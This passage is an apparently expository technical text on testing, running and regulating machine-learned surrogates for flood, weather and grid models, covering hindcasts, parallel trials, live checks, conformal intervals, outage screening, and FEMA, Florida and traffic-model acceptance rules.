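Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs, such as crediting 80% of a predicted flood to yesterday's rain. It can help a developer see why a model failed a response test. Suppose warmth $T$ and sunlight $S$ always rose and fell together in the training data, and three networks learned to predict evaporation as $2T$, $2S$ and $T+S$. On a day when both equal 2, all three predict 4. If $T$ rises to 3 and $S$ stays at 2, they predict 6, 4 and 5. Attribution would show which inputs each network relies on, which helps trace a fault like the one Wi and Steinschneider found.

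Attribution does not show which of the three is right, and it has no threshold for passing. Some methods can also mislead. One common method measures how much the prediction would change if an input changed slightly. When an LSTM's prediction is at its upper limit, another 10 mm of rain barely changes the predicted flow, so this method would attribute almost none of the largest flood on record to rain.

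The pulses that Bayati and colleagues used are more informative than attributions because they have an expected result. For example, a warm day without rain should not raise a rain-fed river. An odd-looking attribution is a good reason to write a new rule of this kind and test the model against it on many catchments, but a sensible-looking attribution is weak evidence that the model would pass.

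## Running the surrogate beside the physics model

Tests on stored data don't expose a surrogate to late weather files, broken river gauges or a duty officer who needs an answer by six in the morning. An agency can find out how it performs under these conditions in two stages. In a hindcast, staff run the surrogate for past dates, using only the information they had on each date. In parallel running, they run it on live inputs beside the existing model, and at first they still base their decisions on the existing model.

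### Hindcasts and live trials

The US Department of Agriculture's Natural Resources Conservation Service forecasts how much water will flow each spring and summer at more than 600 places on western rivers. In *Assessing the new Natural Resources Conservation Service water supply forecast model*, Fleming, Garen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learned replacement for the agency's model. The old model was a statistical regression, not a physics model, but the procedure would suit either. In 20 hindcast cases at 11 locations, from southwestern deserts to a glacier-fed river in Alaska, the typical error was 13% lower than the old model's. They then ran the new system live at five of the locations through the 2020 season.

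The live trial produced only five seasonal totals, one for each location, which is far too few to measure accuracy. It mainly showed that staff could produce the forecasts on time and explain them to water managers. After both stages, Fleming and colleagues judged the system fit for adoption.

The Bureau of Reclamation ran a longer trial, in which competitors issued ten-day river forecasts every day for a year. The bureau's *Data Driven Streamflow Forecasting* (2024) reports that many learned methods beat the benchmark forecasts. The 365 ten-day forecasts cover only about 36 periods that don't overlap, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The bureau now runs the top performer's forecasts live at 20 sites in 13 basins, and Read and colleagues say the evaluation will take two years.

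A trial can rarely last long enough to include the events that matter most. If high river levels make a town close its flood gates twice a year on average, a one-year trial has a chance of about $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of including no closure. It will almost certainly include no 50-year flood, so evidence on large floods has to come from hindcasts and withheld floods. A trial should still cover at least one full year, so that it tests the surrogate on snowmelt, summer storms and low water.

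The trial should compare the surrogate with the forecast the agency issues, which may be better than the raw output of its model. At the California Nevada River Forecast Center, forecasters adjust the output of physics-based models by hand. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the center's issued forecasts. The forecasters did better on both general forecasts and flood alerts, even though the learned models received the observed weather and the forecasters had only weather forecasts. The comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with lead times of 1 to 96 hours, and the learned models could do better only at very short lead times, according to Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*.

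No forecaster corrected the learned models in that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether forecasters would do better with a learned model than with a physics-based one. An agency can find out during parallel running if its forecasters write down their forecast before they see the surrogate's, and again afterwards.

### The log of disagreements

During the trial, staff should log each case in which the two models would lead to different actions. They should record the time, the inputs, both forecasts and the action taken before they know the outcome. Later, they should add what the river or grid did and, if they can find it, the reason for the disagreement.

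Suppose that in one year the models disagreed about closing the gates in 14 separate storms, and the surrogate was right in 10 of them. If the models were equally good, the chance of the surrogate winning 10 or more would be

$$\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{14}\approx 0.09$$

A result this good would occur by luck alone in about one year in eleven. This is mild evidence for the surrogate, and if the old model is adequate, it would be worth running both for a second year before switching.

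Storms on which the models agree don't show which is better, but both models can still be wrong. An emulator is especially likely to share its simulator's mistakes, so the log should also include every flood that both models missed.

### Keep both, switch or withdraw

ECMWF has published an unusually full record of running a learned model beside a physics model. Its learned weather model, AIFS (distinct from the river model AIFL), ran as an experiment for some months. On 25 February 2025 it became operational, meaning that ECMWF supported it around the clock, while the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) kept running (ECMWF, 2025). A learned ensemble followed on 1 July.

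Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, compared the two systems.

| What ECMWF compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Most surface and upper-air quantities | AIFS errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range (up to 15 days) |
| Rain and snow | AIFS about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time |
| Position of tropical cyclones | AIFS substantially better |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | IFS generally better, because AIFS made storms too weak |

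A committee of ECMWF's member states reviewed the results in October 2025 and noted that the learned forecasts changed less from one run to the next.

ECMWF kept its physics-based model, the IFS, alongside its machine-learned model, AIFS. AIFS works on a 31 km grid and the IFS on a 9 km grid, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for high-resolution fields and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. AIFS in its present form also needs the physics-based system to supply its initial conditions, which combine a short earlier forecast with about 60 million observations. Because both models start from the same initial conditions, comparing their forecasts is a weaker safeguard, as a faulty satellite feed could push both the same way.

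The US weather agency, NOAA, launched learned global models in December 2025. Early results suggested that its learned ensemble stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than its physics-based one, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA also pools 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, and its *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combination consistently outperforms either set alone.

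A simple case shows why mixing can help. If two forecasts have errors of the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the error of their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+r)}{2}$$

Averaging reduces the typical error by about 11% when $r=0.6$ but not when $r=1$, so an agency gains little by averaging a simulator with an emulator that copies it closely.

Before the trial, an agency should write down what would lead it to switch to the surrogate, keep both models or withdraw the surrogate. Accuracy should be only one of the conditions. PJM, the US grid operator, found that a learned forecast of its power exchange with neighbouring grids performed exceptionally well on some connections. It planned to put the model into use, but ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's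 Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*).

### Checks on each live forecast

Once people act on the surrogate's forecasts, software can check each one within seconds and send doubtful cases to the fallback. One check measures how unusual the inputs are. If $x$ lists the inputs, $\mu$ their averages in the training data and $\Sigma$ their covariance (which records how they vary together), the Mahalanobis distance $d$ is

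$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the inputs are electricity demand in two neighbouring towns, with a correlation of 0.9. If demand in both towns is two standard deviations above average, the Mahalanobis distance $d$ is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, $d$ is about 8.9. A check on each input separately would pass both cases, because each figure is ordinary on its own.

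The distance covers only the listed inputs, so if a power line opens and the surrogate has no input for the grid's layout, the distance stays small even though the right answer changes.

The balance residual is a second check, and staff can set its threshold from the parallel run. If 99% of the trial's forecasts stayed below the threshold, a surrogate that runs every five minutes will send about three cases a day to the fallback. A jump to 30 a day is a warning even before anyone looks at the individual cases.

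A third check compares several copies of the surrogate trained from different random starting points. Large differences between their predictions are a good reason for doubt, but similar predictions are weak reassurance because the copies can share the same flaw. Baste and colleagues trained five Swiss LSTMs with the same design and data, and each had a ceiling on the flow it could predict, so all five could predict a flood that was far too small.

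A neural network's own confidence scores may also be unreliable. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a learned algorithm on data from the eastern US grid and found that scores based on experts' judgements predicted behaviour that the algorithm's own scores missed (*An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead*, 2024).

### Prediction intervals and their guarantee

A prediction interval is a range, such as 3.1 to 3.5 metres, that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Split conformal prediction can build one around any model's predictions, whatever the distribution of its errors.

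The tester holds back $n$ past cases from training and records the size of the model's error on each, $e_i=|y_i-\hat y_i|$. Let $e_{n+1}$ be the unknown error of the next forecast. Assume that the $n+1$ errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Then the next error is equally likely to rank first, second or anywhere else among them, and the chance that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest recorded error $e_{(k)}$ satisfies

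$$P\left(e_{n+1}\le e_{(k)}\right)\ge\frac{k}{n+1}$$

For 90% coverage with 99 held-back cases, $k$ must be 90. If the 90th smallest error was 18 cm, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 18 cm.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which fails when conditions change. Suppose past errors followed a bell curve, so that the 90% margin is 1.645 standard deviations. If a violent storm doubles the typical error, the same margin is 0.82 of the new standard deviation, and the interval contains the true level 59% of the time, while the forecaster's screen still shows 90%.

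The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If floods occur on 2% of days and the intervals miss the true value on all of those days, they can still reach 90% coverage overall by containing it on 92% of the other days.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tests a way to decide which single-line outages a control room can leave out of its full AC power flow calculations. A fast linear approximation scored each outage, and Manoharan set the cut-off on past data so that at most 15% of skipped outages would overload a line. When the grid became more heavily loaded, 50% to 86% of the skipped outages overloaded a line on two of the three test grids. Updating the cut-off as results came in helped but did not fix the problem, because the approximation gave many dangerous outages the same score as safe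 ones.

Manoharan runs the full solver on a fresh random sample of outages at every operating point and sets the cut-off from that sample. Because the sample comes from present conditions, the method does not assume that they resemble past ones. A small sample without overloads proves little, as with a perfect score on a handful of floods. To be 90% confident that fewer than 15% of the skippable outages cause overloads, the operator needs a sample of 15 with no overloads. A 5% limit requires a sample of 45 with none. In the tests the method stayed within its 15% limit and saved 29% to 75% of the solver runs. A control room would probably find 15% far too loose, and with a 1% limit the method had to run the solver on every outage for two of the three grids.

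### Screening 10,000 outages

Suppose a control room must check 10,000 possible outages, of which 100 are dangerous. A surrogate flags 500, and a conventional solver checks those and confirms that 99 are dangerous. The other 401 are false alarms, which only use extra solver time. The remaining dangerous outage is among the 9,500 that the solver did not check.

Manoharan's solver took about 12 milliseconds per outage on a 300-bus grid, so checking all 10,000 outages takes 120 seconds and checking 500 takes 6. If the surrogate takes one second to select those 500, the operator saves 113 seconds. Twenty processors could check all 10,000 in 6 seconds without a surrogate, so the saving matters most on larger grids or for pairs of outages, since 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs.

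The surrogate saved 9,500 solver runs and missed one case, so it was worth using only if avoiding a miss is worth less than 9,500 runs. For four invented settings of the same surrogate, the table shows the total of solver runs and misses, with each miss converted to an equivalent number of runs.

| Cases flagged | Dangerous cases missed | Total if a miss costs 1,000 runs | Total if a miss costs 10,000 runs |
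|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 10,200 | 100,200 |
| 500 | 1 | **1,500** | 10,500 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | **2,000** |
| All 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If missing a dangerous case is as bad as 1,000 extra solver runs, the operator should flag 500 cases for the solver to check, and if it is as bad as 10,000 runs, the operator should flag 2,000. In general, if a miss is as bad as $C$ extra runs, the solver should check every case whose chance of being dangerous exceeds $1/C$.

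$C$ is enormous when measured in money. Suppose a line fails once in ten years, and its failure would cause a blackout costing 100 million pounds if the grid were unprepared. The chance that it fails in the next five minutes is about one in a million, so missing this case costs about 100 pounds on average. A 12-millisecond solver run costs a tiny fraction of a penny. On those figures, the operator should check every case there is time for. The surrogate is then most useful for ranking the cases, so that the solver can start with the most dangerous and continue until time runs out.

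One test is also not enough evidence for the zero misses in the third row. A surrogate that catches all 100 dangerous cases in a test could still have a true miss rate of 3%. If each miss counts as 10,000 runs, that would be worse than checking every case. The surrogate would have to catch about 375 dangerous cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that the 2,000-case setting beats a full check.

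In live use, nobody sees the missed case unless the line fails. Random checks of unflagged outages are unlikely to catch a single miss, but they can detect a breakdown of the surrogate. A random check of 200 unflagged outages would include the one dangerous case only about 2% of the time. If the surrogate broke down and 5% of the unflagged outages were dangerous, a random check of 45 would find at least one 90% of the time.

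*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) lets operators choose a tolerance for missing every severe combination of simultaneous component failures. A model proposes combinations that are likely to be severe, and a solver checks them. If each proposal is severe with probability $p$, the chance that $B$ independent proposals include no severe case is $(1-p)^B$. With $p=0.2$, a tolerance of 1% requires 21 solver runs, and a smaller tolerance requires more. The method therefore guarantees only a high chance of finding at least one severe combination, and others may remain.

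### The surrogate's answer as the solver's first guess

A grid operator can also use the surrogate's answer as the first guess for the Newton–Raphson solver. The final answer must still satisfy the power-flow equations.

In the earlier example of two lines carrying power to a town, $P=10\sin\theta$ and the demand is 9, so the correct angle is 64.2 degrees. Starting from zero, the solver reaches 51.6, then 62.3, then 64.1 degrees. Starting from a surrogate's estimate of 56 degrees, it reaches 63.3 and then 64.1, which saves one step.

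A bad guess from the surrogate can still lead the solver to an unstable solution. An angle of 115.8 degrees satisfies the equation because it has the same sine as the stable angle, 64.2 degrees, but a real grid cannot run steadily there. If the surrogate suggested 100 degrees, the solver would settle on 115.8. The residual would be zero there too, so operators need to check separately that the solver found the stable solution.

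The strongest evidence for learned starting points comes from grids close to voltage collapse, where conventional starts often fail. In *Newton's Lantern*, Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri (2026) tested 30 such cases on a 2,000-bus grid. The solver failed on all 30 from both standard starts, one with every voltage at its nominal value and every angle at zero, and the other with angles from the DC approximation. It solved all 30 from learned starts in about 14 or 15 steps.

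On a 500-bus grid, the solver solved all 30 cases from the standard starts, but only 27 from the starts given by a neural network trained to match exact solutions. Bose and colleagues then trained the network to reduce the number of solver steps, and the solver solved all 30 from its starts. A start's distance from the solution was a poor guide to whether the solver would succeed. On the 2,000-bus grid, the DC start was closer to the solution than any learned start, but the solver failed from it every time. If a solver fails from a learned start, it should try a standard one before the operator concludes that the grid has no solution.

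On an easy grid, the surrogate may not help. *WARP* (2026) reports that on a 118-bus benchmark the solver took an average of 4.6 steps from a learned starting point, 4.0 from the standard one and 3.0 from the DC approximation.

Relying on the solver for the final answer also gives up most of the surrogate's speed. In tests on two heavily loaded grids, *Scale-Adaptive Power Flow Analysis with Local Topology Slicing and Multi-Task Graph Learning* (2026) found that starting the solver from the network's prediction raised the share of cases solved by 40% on one grid and cut running time by 16% and 20% on the two grids. The network alone was 535 and 233 times faster than the solver.

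The network in *GridSFM* (2026) proposes generator settings, and a Newton solver then finds voltages and angles that balance them. Because a solver checks only the equations it solves, this step does not ensure that the settings are low-cost or that every line stays within its limits.

### Keeping the fallback usable

A fallback must be ready in time. The full simulation of the lower Têt takes about three hours to produce a six-hour forecast, so a duty officer who rejects the emulator's map at midnight gets the replacement at about three in the morning, when half the warning time has passed. Rejections also tend to happen together, because one unusual storm can trigger the distance check on every river in a region. To reduce the delay, an agency can start the simulator at the first warning or prepare a library of simulated maps in advance.

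A physics model that nobody uses also goes out of date. Engineers raise an embankment or open a new power line and have no reason to update the model, and the people who knew its weak points retire. This risk seems real, but neither ERCOT nor PJM reports such a loss of skill in its account of adopting machine learning. An agency that keeps both kinds of model needs staff who understand each, and ERCOT and PJM both describe a shortage of people who understand the learned ones. ERCOT has traditionally hired people with power-systems experience, so few of its staff are prepared to develop machine-learning tools. It also expects the learned models to need continuous tuning as the grid changes.

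PJM reports that its staff successfully tested a learned method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency, but internal discussion suggested that operators would still have to verify each plan before issuing it. They can do that only if they practise. Working a regular shift on the fallback model would keep them in practice and the model in working order. ECMWF gets much the same benefit from running the IFS every day.

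The surrogate also becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, weekday peak demand on PJM's grid fell by 10.4% on average. Walter and colleagues say that a gradual decline in performance makes it hard to know when to retrain a model or switch to a backup, and that alarms help only if staff are available to respond. An agency can make the decision easier by setting an error level for switching during the parallel run.

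A retrained surrogate is a new model, and the evidence for the old one does not automatically apply to it. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS, its learned ensemble performed worse starting from the new IFS's data. ECMWF therefore retrained the ensemble, partly on test output from the new IFS, and switched to the new versions of both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026. Users had test data for several months beforehand, according to ECMWF's *Confirmation*. ECMWF scored the retrained ensemble on January to March 2026, which came after its training data but covers only one season. After the switch, the old ensemble was no longer a good fallback, because the inputs it was trained on were no longer available.

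Outside comparisons also become outdated. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), a study of ECMWF's learned and physics-based wind forecasts, calls for new comparisons because both systems changed in May 2026.

After any retraining, staff should repeat the tests on unseen places, extremes and changed inputs, and recalculate the prediction intervals and the thresholds for live checks. They should also rerun every case in the log of disagreements, because a version with a lower average error can still do worse in one valley. Developers should keep some of the newest records out of the new training set, because those records make the best test.

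Users also need time to test a new version beside the old one. On 27 July 2026 the US National Weather Service introduced a retrained version of its learned global model to improve forecasts of rain and cyclone intensity. The retraining used a new training score and fine-tuning on four years of the agency's own weather analyses. National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) is timed at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time, more than seven hours after the start time of the first forecast it covers. A flood service that relied on that notice would have had no chance to run such a test.

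## What regulators require before a model is accepted

Depending on its use, a surrogate that has passed all of its developer's tests may still need someone else's approval before an agency can use it. Regulators have written detailed rules for the models used in flood-insurance maps, road schemes and grid studies, but very few for the models used in day-to-day forecasts. Some of these rules are law, and others are guidance that an agency may depart from if it can justify the alternative.

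| Rules | Force | Main use | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flood-map regulation | Federal regulation | Insurance maps | A public agency with flood duties |
| Florida's flood-model standards | State standards under a statute | Insurance rates | The developer, with an audit by state experts |
| British and US traffic criteria | Guidance | Planning roads | The team that built the model |
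| North American grid standards | Mandatory standards | Grid planning and operation | Grid planners, operators and plant owners |
| EU AI Act | EU law | Operating roads and utilities | Usually the supplier |

### Live forecasts

No regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to test a live flood or traffic forecasting model before it goes into use. The organisation that issues the forecasts does its own checks. By September 2026 the US National Weather Service had extended its flood inundation maps to nearly the whole country, according to Insurance Journal's *Nearly 100% of US Now Covered by NOAA's Flood Mapping Tool* (2026). The federal rules for flood-insurance maps don't apply to those forecasts. The hydrologists who disputed the scores of Google's flood model also had no official pass mark to judge it by.

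China comes closer with its national standard for hydrological forecasting, whose 2008 edition has forecasters grade each forecasting scheme on past floods. When forecasting runoff from rain, a predicted peak is acceptable if it is within 20% of the measured one. At least 70% of a scheme's forecasts must be acceptable before an office may use it for formal forecasts, and 85% for the top grade. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, and the test is not independent because the forecasting service does the grading. A scheme can also easily pass by luck on a short record. One that is really acceptable 60% of the time would reach 70% in about one in four tests of 20 floods.

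Requirements differ for flood maps and forecasts because a map fixes a property owner's obligations for years, and the owner needs some way to contest it. A forecast can be checked against the river within days. That check is enough for ordinary high water, but it comes too late for a 50-year flood, and learned models have their weakest record on such floods.

### FEMA's three conditions

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) produces the maps for the US National Flood Insurance Program, or NFIP. They determine who must buy flood insurance and how high new buildings must stand. The binding rule on models is paragraph 65.6(a)(6) of Title 44 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets three conditions for any program that supports a change to a map:

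- A government agency responsible for flood control or flood-plain regulation must have reviewed and accepted the program. If the agency is not a federal one, an official must certify that it has reviewed, tested and accepted it.
- The program must have good documentation, including source code and user manuals.
- FEMA and everyone whom the map affects, now or later, must be able to obtain the program. If no federal agency distributes it, the owner must send FEMA the code and manuals free of charge and let FEMA release them to those people.

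FEMA also publishes guidance, which it describes as not mandatory, on how to meet the conditions. It reissued the document on numerical models in November 2024, but the details below come from the superseded edition, *Accepting Numerical Models for Use in the NFIP* (2018). Their substance has probably changed little. FEMA's *2024 Guidance and Standards Maintenance Cycle and Standards Public Review Announcements* (2024) gives plans for the November release without mentioning this document, and the document's central test already appears in a FEMA memo (2001). Applicants should still check every point against the 2024 edition.

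FEMA keeps lists of accepted models and can't accept a study that uses any other. A federal agency can certify a model for the whole country, but a state or regional agency can certify one only for its own territory. FEMA does no testing itself. It sometimes reviewed proprietary models until 2004, but now leaves that work to the certifying agency.

That agency must conclude that the model is scientifically correct and rests on "sound hydrodynamic, hydrologic, or hydraulic principles". It may rely on papers by people other than the developers. It must also test the model against measured data or show that the model's results are comparable to those of a similar model on FEMA's lists. It must then describe real cases in which it has used the model. FEMA sets no minimum accuracy.

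Local acceptance can be mostly paperwork. Autodesk's *FEMA Local Model Certification Letter Template (Appendix 3)* is a one-page request to accept a flood model because another jurisdiction, Sacramento, has already accepted it. The official who signs it reports no test results. According to English (2026), in *Using InfoWorks ICM in NFIP studies*, engineers at the consultancy Michael Baker International said that one such acceptance took about a month. English writes for Autodesk, which sells InfoWorks ICM, but notes that each acceptance covers one jurisdiction and one model version.

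It is reasonable to rely on earlier acceptance elsewhere for software like InfoWorks ICM, because it solves flow equations on whatever terrain the engineer supplies. A trained network may fail on new terrain, so a second city should run its own tests even if FEMA's process does not require them.

### A neural emulator under these rules

FEMA does not appear to have ruled on a neural emulator, so we can only infer how its rules would apply to one. For example, a county flood district might train a network on HEC-RAS simulations of its main river and want to use it to revise the insurance map.

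FEMA's guidance sorts software into three categories. Category 1 tools prepare the inputs of a listed model or display its outputs, and need no approval. Category 2 tools emulate a listed model with rewritten source code, and Category 3 tools use new methods. Both must meet all three conditions in the regulation. The county's emulator fits the description of Category 2, although FEMA's example is software that reproduces the functions of HEC-1, an older hydrology program, by coding the same calculations again. A neural network does not repeat those calculations. A model trained on river gauges would belong in Category 3.

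The county could probably avoid the question by using the emulator only to choose which storms to simulate and having HEC-RAS calculate every water level on the map. The emulator would then be close to a Category 1 tool.

Otherwise the county has to show that the emulator rests on sound hydraulic principles. It could argue that HEC-RAS does and that the network has learned to reproduce it, but a reviewer could answer that the network enforces none of those principles on a new flood, and that the balance residual measures how far it departs from them. The argument would be easier for a hybrid such as Wu and colleagues' flood solver, which keeps the conventional equations and learns only the flux between cells. The county may also lack the independent papers that FEMA's guidance mentions, since few outsiders study a network built for a single river.

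The accuracy test is the easy requirement because the guidance accepts either measured data or a comparison with a listed model. The county could compare the emulator with the same simulator that trained it. This would show only that the emulator reproduces the simulator, so a careful agency would also ask for high-water marks from real floods.

The most serious obstacle may be practical, because some surrogates can't predict the effects of changes to the terrain. People ask FEMA to revise a map largely because something on the ground has changed, such as a new embankment, bridge or channel, and engineers then model the river before and after the project. The Têt emulator, for example, would not help with this, because its training included no changes to the terrain.

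When the Army Corps of Engineers replaced its HEC-2 program with HEC-RAS, FEMA's guidance required engineers who converted an existing study to rerun the old model in the new program and explain every difference in water level. Most differences came from known causes, such as the way each program handles bridges. The county could measure its emulator's differences from HEC-RAS in the same way, but explaining them would be harder because the network has no bridge routine to examine.

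The converted model also had to match the water levels on the existing map within 0.5 foot (about 15 cm) at the upstream and downstream ends of the revised stretch, unless the engineers showed that this was inappropriate. The rule makes neighbouring parts of the map join up, but it does not test accuracy between the two ends, as this invented stretch of river shows.

| Water level in feet | Upstream end | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Downstream end |
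|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing map | 112.0 | 109.5 | 107.2 | 104.8 | 102.0 |
| Revised model | 112.3 | 110.1 | 109.4 | 105.5 | 101.8 |
| Difference | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

The revised model meets the rule even though it predicts water more than two feet higher at point 3. A new embankment or a mistake could explain the rise.

### Are trained weights source code?

The regulation requires source code so that people can check the method behind their flood level. The code that runs a trained network is short and nearly the same for every river, while the trained weights determine the water level at a particular house. A developer who released the code without the weights would at best comply with the wording of the rule, because people still could not check their flood level.

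An affected owner would have a good case for seeing a surrogate's weights, whether FEMA treated them as code or as input data. Engineers have to hand over a conventional model's input data with their study, so arguing that weights are data should not help a developer much.

Training data are harder to classify, because they are neither code nor input. An owner would still want to know whether the training floods included any as large as the 100-year flood on the map. For an emulator, the county could hand over the HEC-RAS model that generated the training examples, so that anyone could produce more. For a model trained on observations, the river records are often public, but the licence for the weather data may forbid sharing them. FEMA's existing disclosure agreements require a person who appeals to protect the developer's proprietary rights, and they could probably cover weights and training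 data too.

An owner can appeal the mapped 100-year flood level only by arguing that it is scientifically or technically incorrect. With the emulator's weights, the owner's engineer could rerun it, calculate its balance residual, and test its response to more inflow, but the quickest check would be to run HEC-RAS at the property. If the two levels differed, the county would have to defend the emulator's result against that of HEC-RAS, the model it approximates.

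An emulator would hardly be worth this trouble for a single map, because a study needs only about half a dozen floods, and even simulations as slow as those of the Têt would finish in under three days. It may be worth it for FEMA's next generation of flood data, which will cover everything from 5-year to 2,000-year events. If producing that data took 5,000 simulated storms at ten hours each, one machine would need nearly six years and a hundred machines three weeks. An emulator as fast as the Têt one would need about four hours.

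### The floodplain managers' objections

The Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM), whose members include the local officials who enforce flood rules, opposes proprietary and AI-based models for regulatory maps. In its comments to the US government, *FEMA's National Flood Mapping Program and the Importance of Flood Hazard Identification* (2025), ASFPM argues that property owners can't inspect or rerun such models and have no way to appeal, and that companies can change the models without notice. First Street, whose flood scores appear on property websites, generally does not update a score when someone disputes it.

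The association also compares engineering models with what it calls non-engineering AI models on the nine criteria of a 2025 executive order on federal science. Engineering models get "yes" on all nine. The AI models get "no" on six, including reproducibility and transparency, and "unknown" on the other three.

This comparison mixes up whether a model is learned with whether it is secret. Anyone could reproduce the results of a network with published weights, because it gives the same answer to the same input each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The developer could also report its errors. A secret physics model would fail most of the criteria on which the association faults AI.

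ASFPM has a better argument about accountability. A professional engineer who seals a flood study is legally liable for it and can lose their licence, whereas "There is no ethical board for an algorithm". An engineer could in principle seal a study that used an emulator, just as engineers seal studies that use HEC-RAS. But engineers may be unwilling to risk their licences on a network whose errors they can't explain, and that could keep emulators out of flood studies before FEMA decides whether to accept them.

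The association still recommends learned or proprietary models for raising awareness and for screening. It cites the Illinois State Water Survey, which used First Street's data to find areas of possible concern. It also concedes that two-thirds of the country's streams, rivers and coastlines have no flood map. In those places, a learned or proprietary model may be the only option.

### Florida's commission

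FEMA's lists include some proprietary software, such as a version of the Danish program MIKE, which FEMA's *National Models* marks as not in the public domain. Florida has gone further by setting up a system to vet proprietary models that outsiders cannot freely inspect. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts, under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* to judge the models used to set insurance rates. The commission now sets standards for flood models too.

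In November 2024 the commission accepted three flood models (Insurance Journal, 2024). Two came from companies, Karen Clark & Co. and Impact Forecasting, which belongs to Aon. Teams from eight universities and their partners developed the third, which is public. Developers must certify that their models meet seven groups of standards, which Impact Forecasting (2024) lists as general, meteorological, hydrological and hydraulic, vulnerability (how badly water damages buildings), actuarial, statistical, and computer standards. The commission's auditors then visit the developers. They spent five days with the public model's developers in May 2024 and three more in September, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2024).

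Acceptance applies to one version of a model and expires. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) lists the same build of one company's hurricane model three times between September and November 2023, because the software platform it ran on was updated from release 2.29 to 2.30 and then 2.31. A supplier that retrained a surrogate every month would find these rules very demanding, though retraining changes a model far more than a new platform does.

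The commission has begun to consider AI. Before a 2025 audit, it told its auditors to discuss an "Artificial Intelligence (AI) issue" with the developers of a hurricane model as part of the computer standards. The audit plan does not define the issue (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025). The commission must revise its flood standards at least every four years, and the current edition is the *Flood Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). At the federal level, a draft bill from Rep. Franklin's office (2026) calls for recommended standards for validating tools that assess natural-hazard risk.

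A model that puts too much water in one street and too little in the next may still estimate the average yearly loss across a county well enough for insurance. Florida's approval of a model for insurance use is therefore weak evidence that the model could guide an evacuation.

### Traffic counts and the GEH score

Planners check a traffic simulation by comparing its flows with roadside counts. The usual score is the GEH statistic, named after its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers:

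$$\text{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

Here $M$ is the modelled flow and $C$ the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If the modelled flow is 1,100 and the counted flow is 1,000, the score is $\sqrt{20{,}000/2{,}100}$, or 3.1. A score of zero means a perfect match, and planners usually treat anything below 5 as good.

The formula is a compromise between absolute and percentage error. A 10% overestimate scores 1.0 on a road with 100 vehicles an hour and 3.1 on a road with 1,000. With a count of 1,000, any modelled flow from about 850 to 1,160 scores below 5. With a count of 100, a modelled flow of 156 also scores below 5. The score is meant for hourly flows. On a daily total of 10,000 vehicles, the same 10% overestimate scores 9.8.

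Britain's Department for Transport sets out its criteria in its Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG), which it expects schemes seeking its funding to follow.

| What the planner compares | Guideline | Share that should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, count below 700 an hour | Within 100 vehicles an hour | More than 85% of links |
| Flow, count from 700 to 2,700 | Within 15% | More than 85% of links |
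| Flow, count above 2,700 | Within 400 vehicles an hour | More than 85% of links |
| GEH, any count | Below 5 | More than 85% of links |
| Journey time along a route | Within 15%, or one minute if that is more | More than 85% of routes |

A link passes if it meets either the flow guideline or the GEH guideline. The department warns that a model can miss some guidelines and still be fit for its purpose, or meet them all and be unfit. The latter could happen if, for example, the 15% of links allowed to fail include the road that the scheme is about.

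The US Federal Highway Administration used to offer similar criteria. Its current guidance on traffic microsimulation, the 2019 update to volume III of the *Traffic Analysis Toolbox*, instead compares the model's error with the normal variation between days. Analysts group days with similar conditions, choose one real day to represent the group, and apply four tests:

- About 95% of the simulated values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the representative day.
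- About two-thirds lie within one standard deviation.
- The average size of the error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the other days in the group.
- The average error, counting overestimates against underestimates, is no larger than a third of that difference.

Suppose the travel time on a road typically differs by three minutes between the representative day and the others. A simulation that is always two minutes slow passes the error-size test because its error is less than three minutes, but it fails the bias test, which allows only one minute. This method is better than a fixed pass mark because it is stricter for roads where traffic varies little, but it needs many days of data, which a small council may not have.

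Both sets of criteria were written for simulations. A council that used an emulator would have to apply them to the emulator's own flows, because two acceptable errors can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the count is 1,000, the simulation gives 1,100 and the emulator gives 1,210. The simulation scores 3.1 against the count and the emulator scores 3.2 against the simulation, so both pass, but the emulator scores 6.3 against the count and fails.

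### What matching today's counts leaves out

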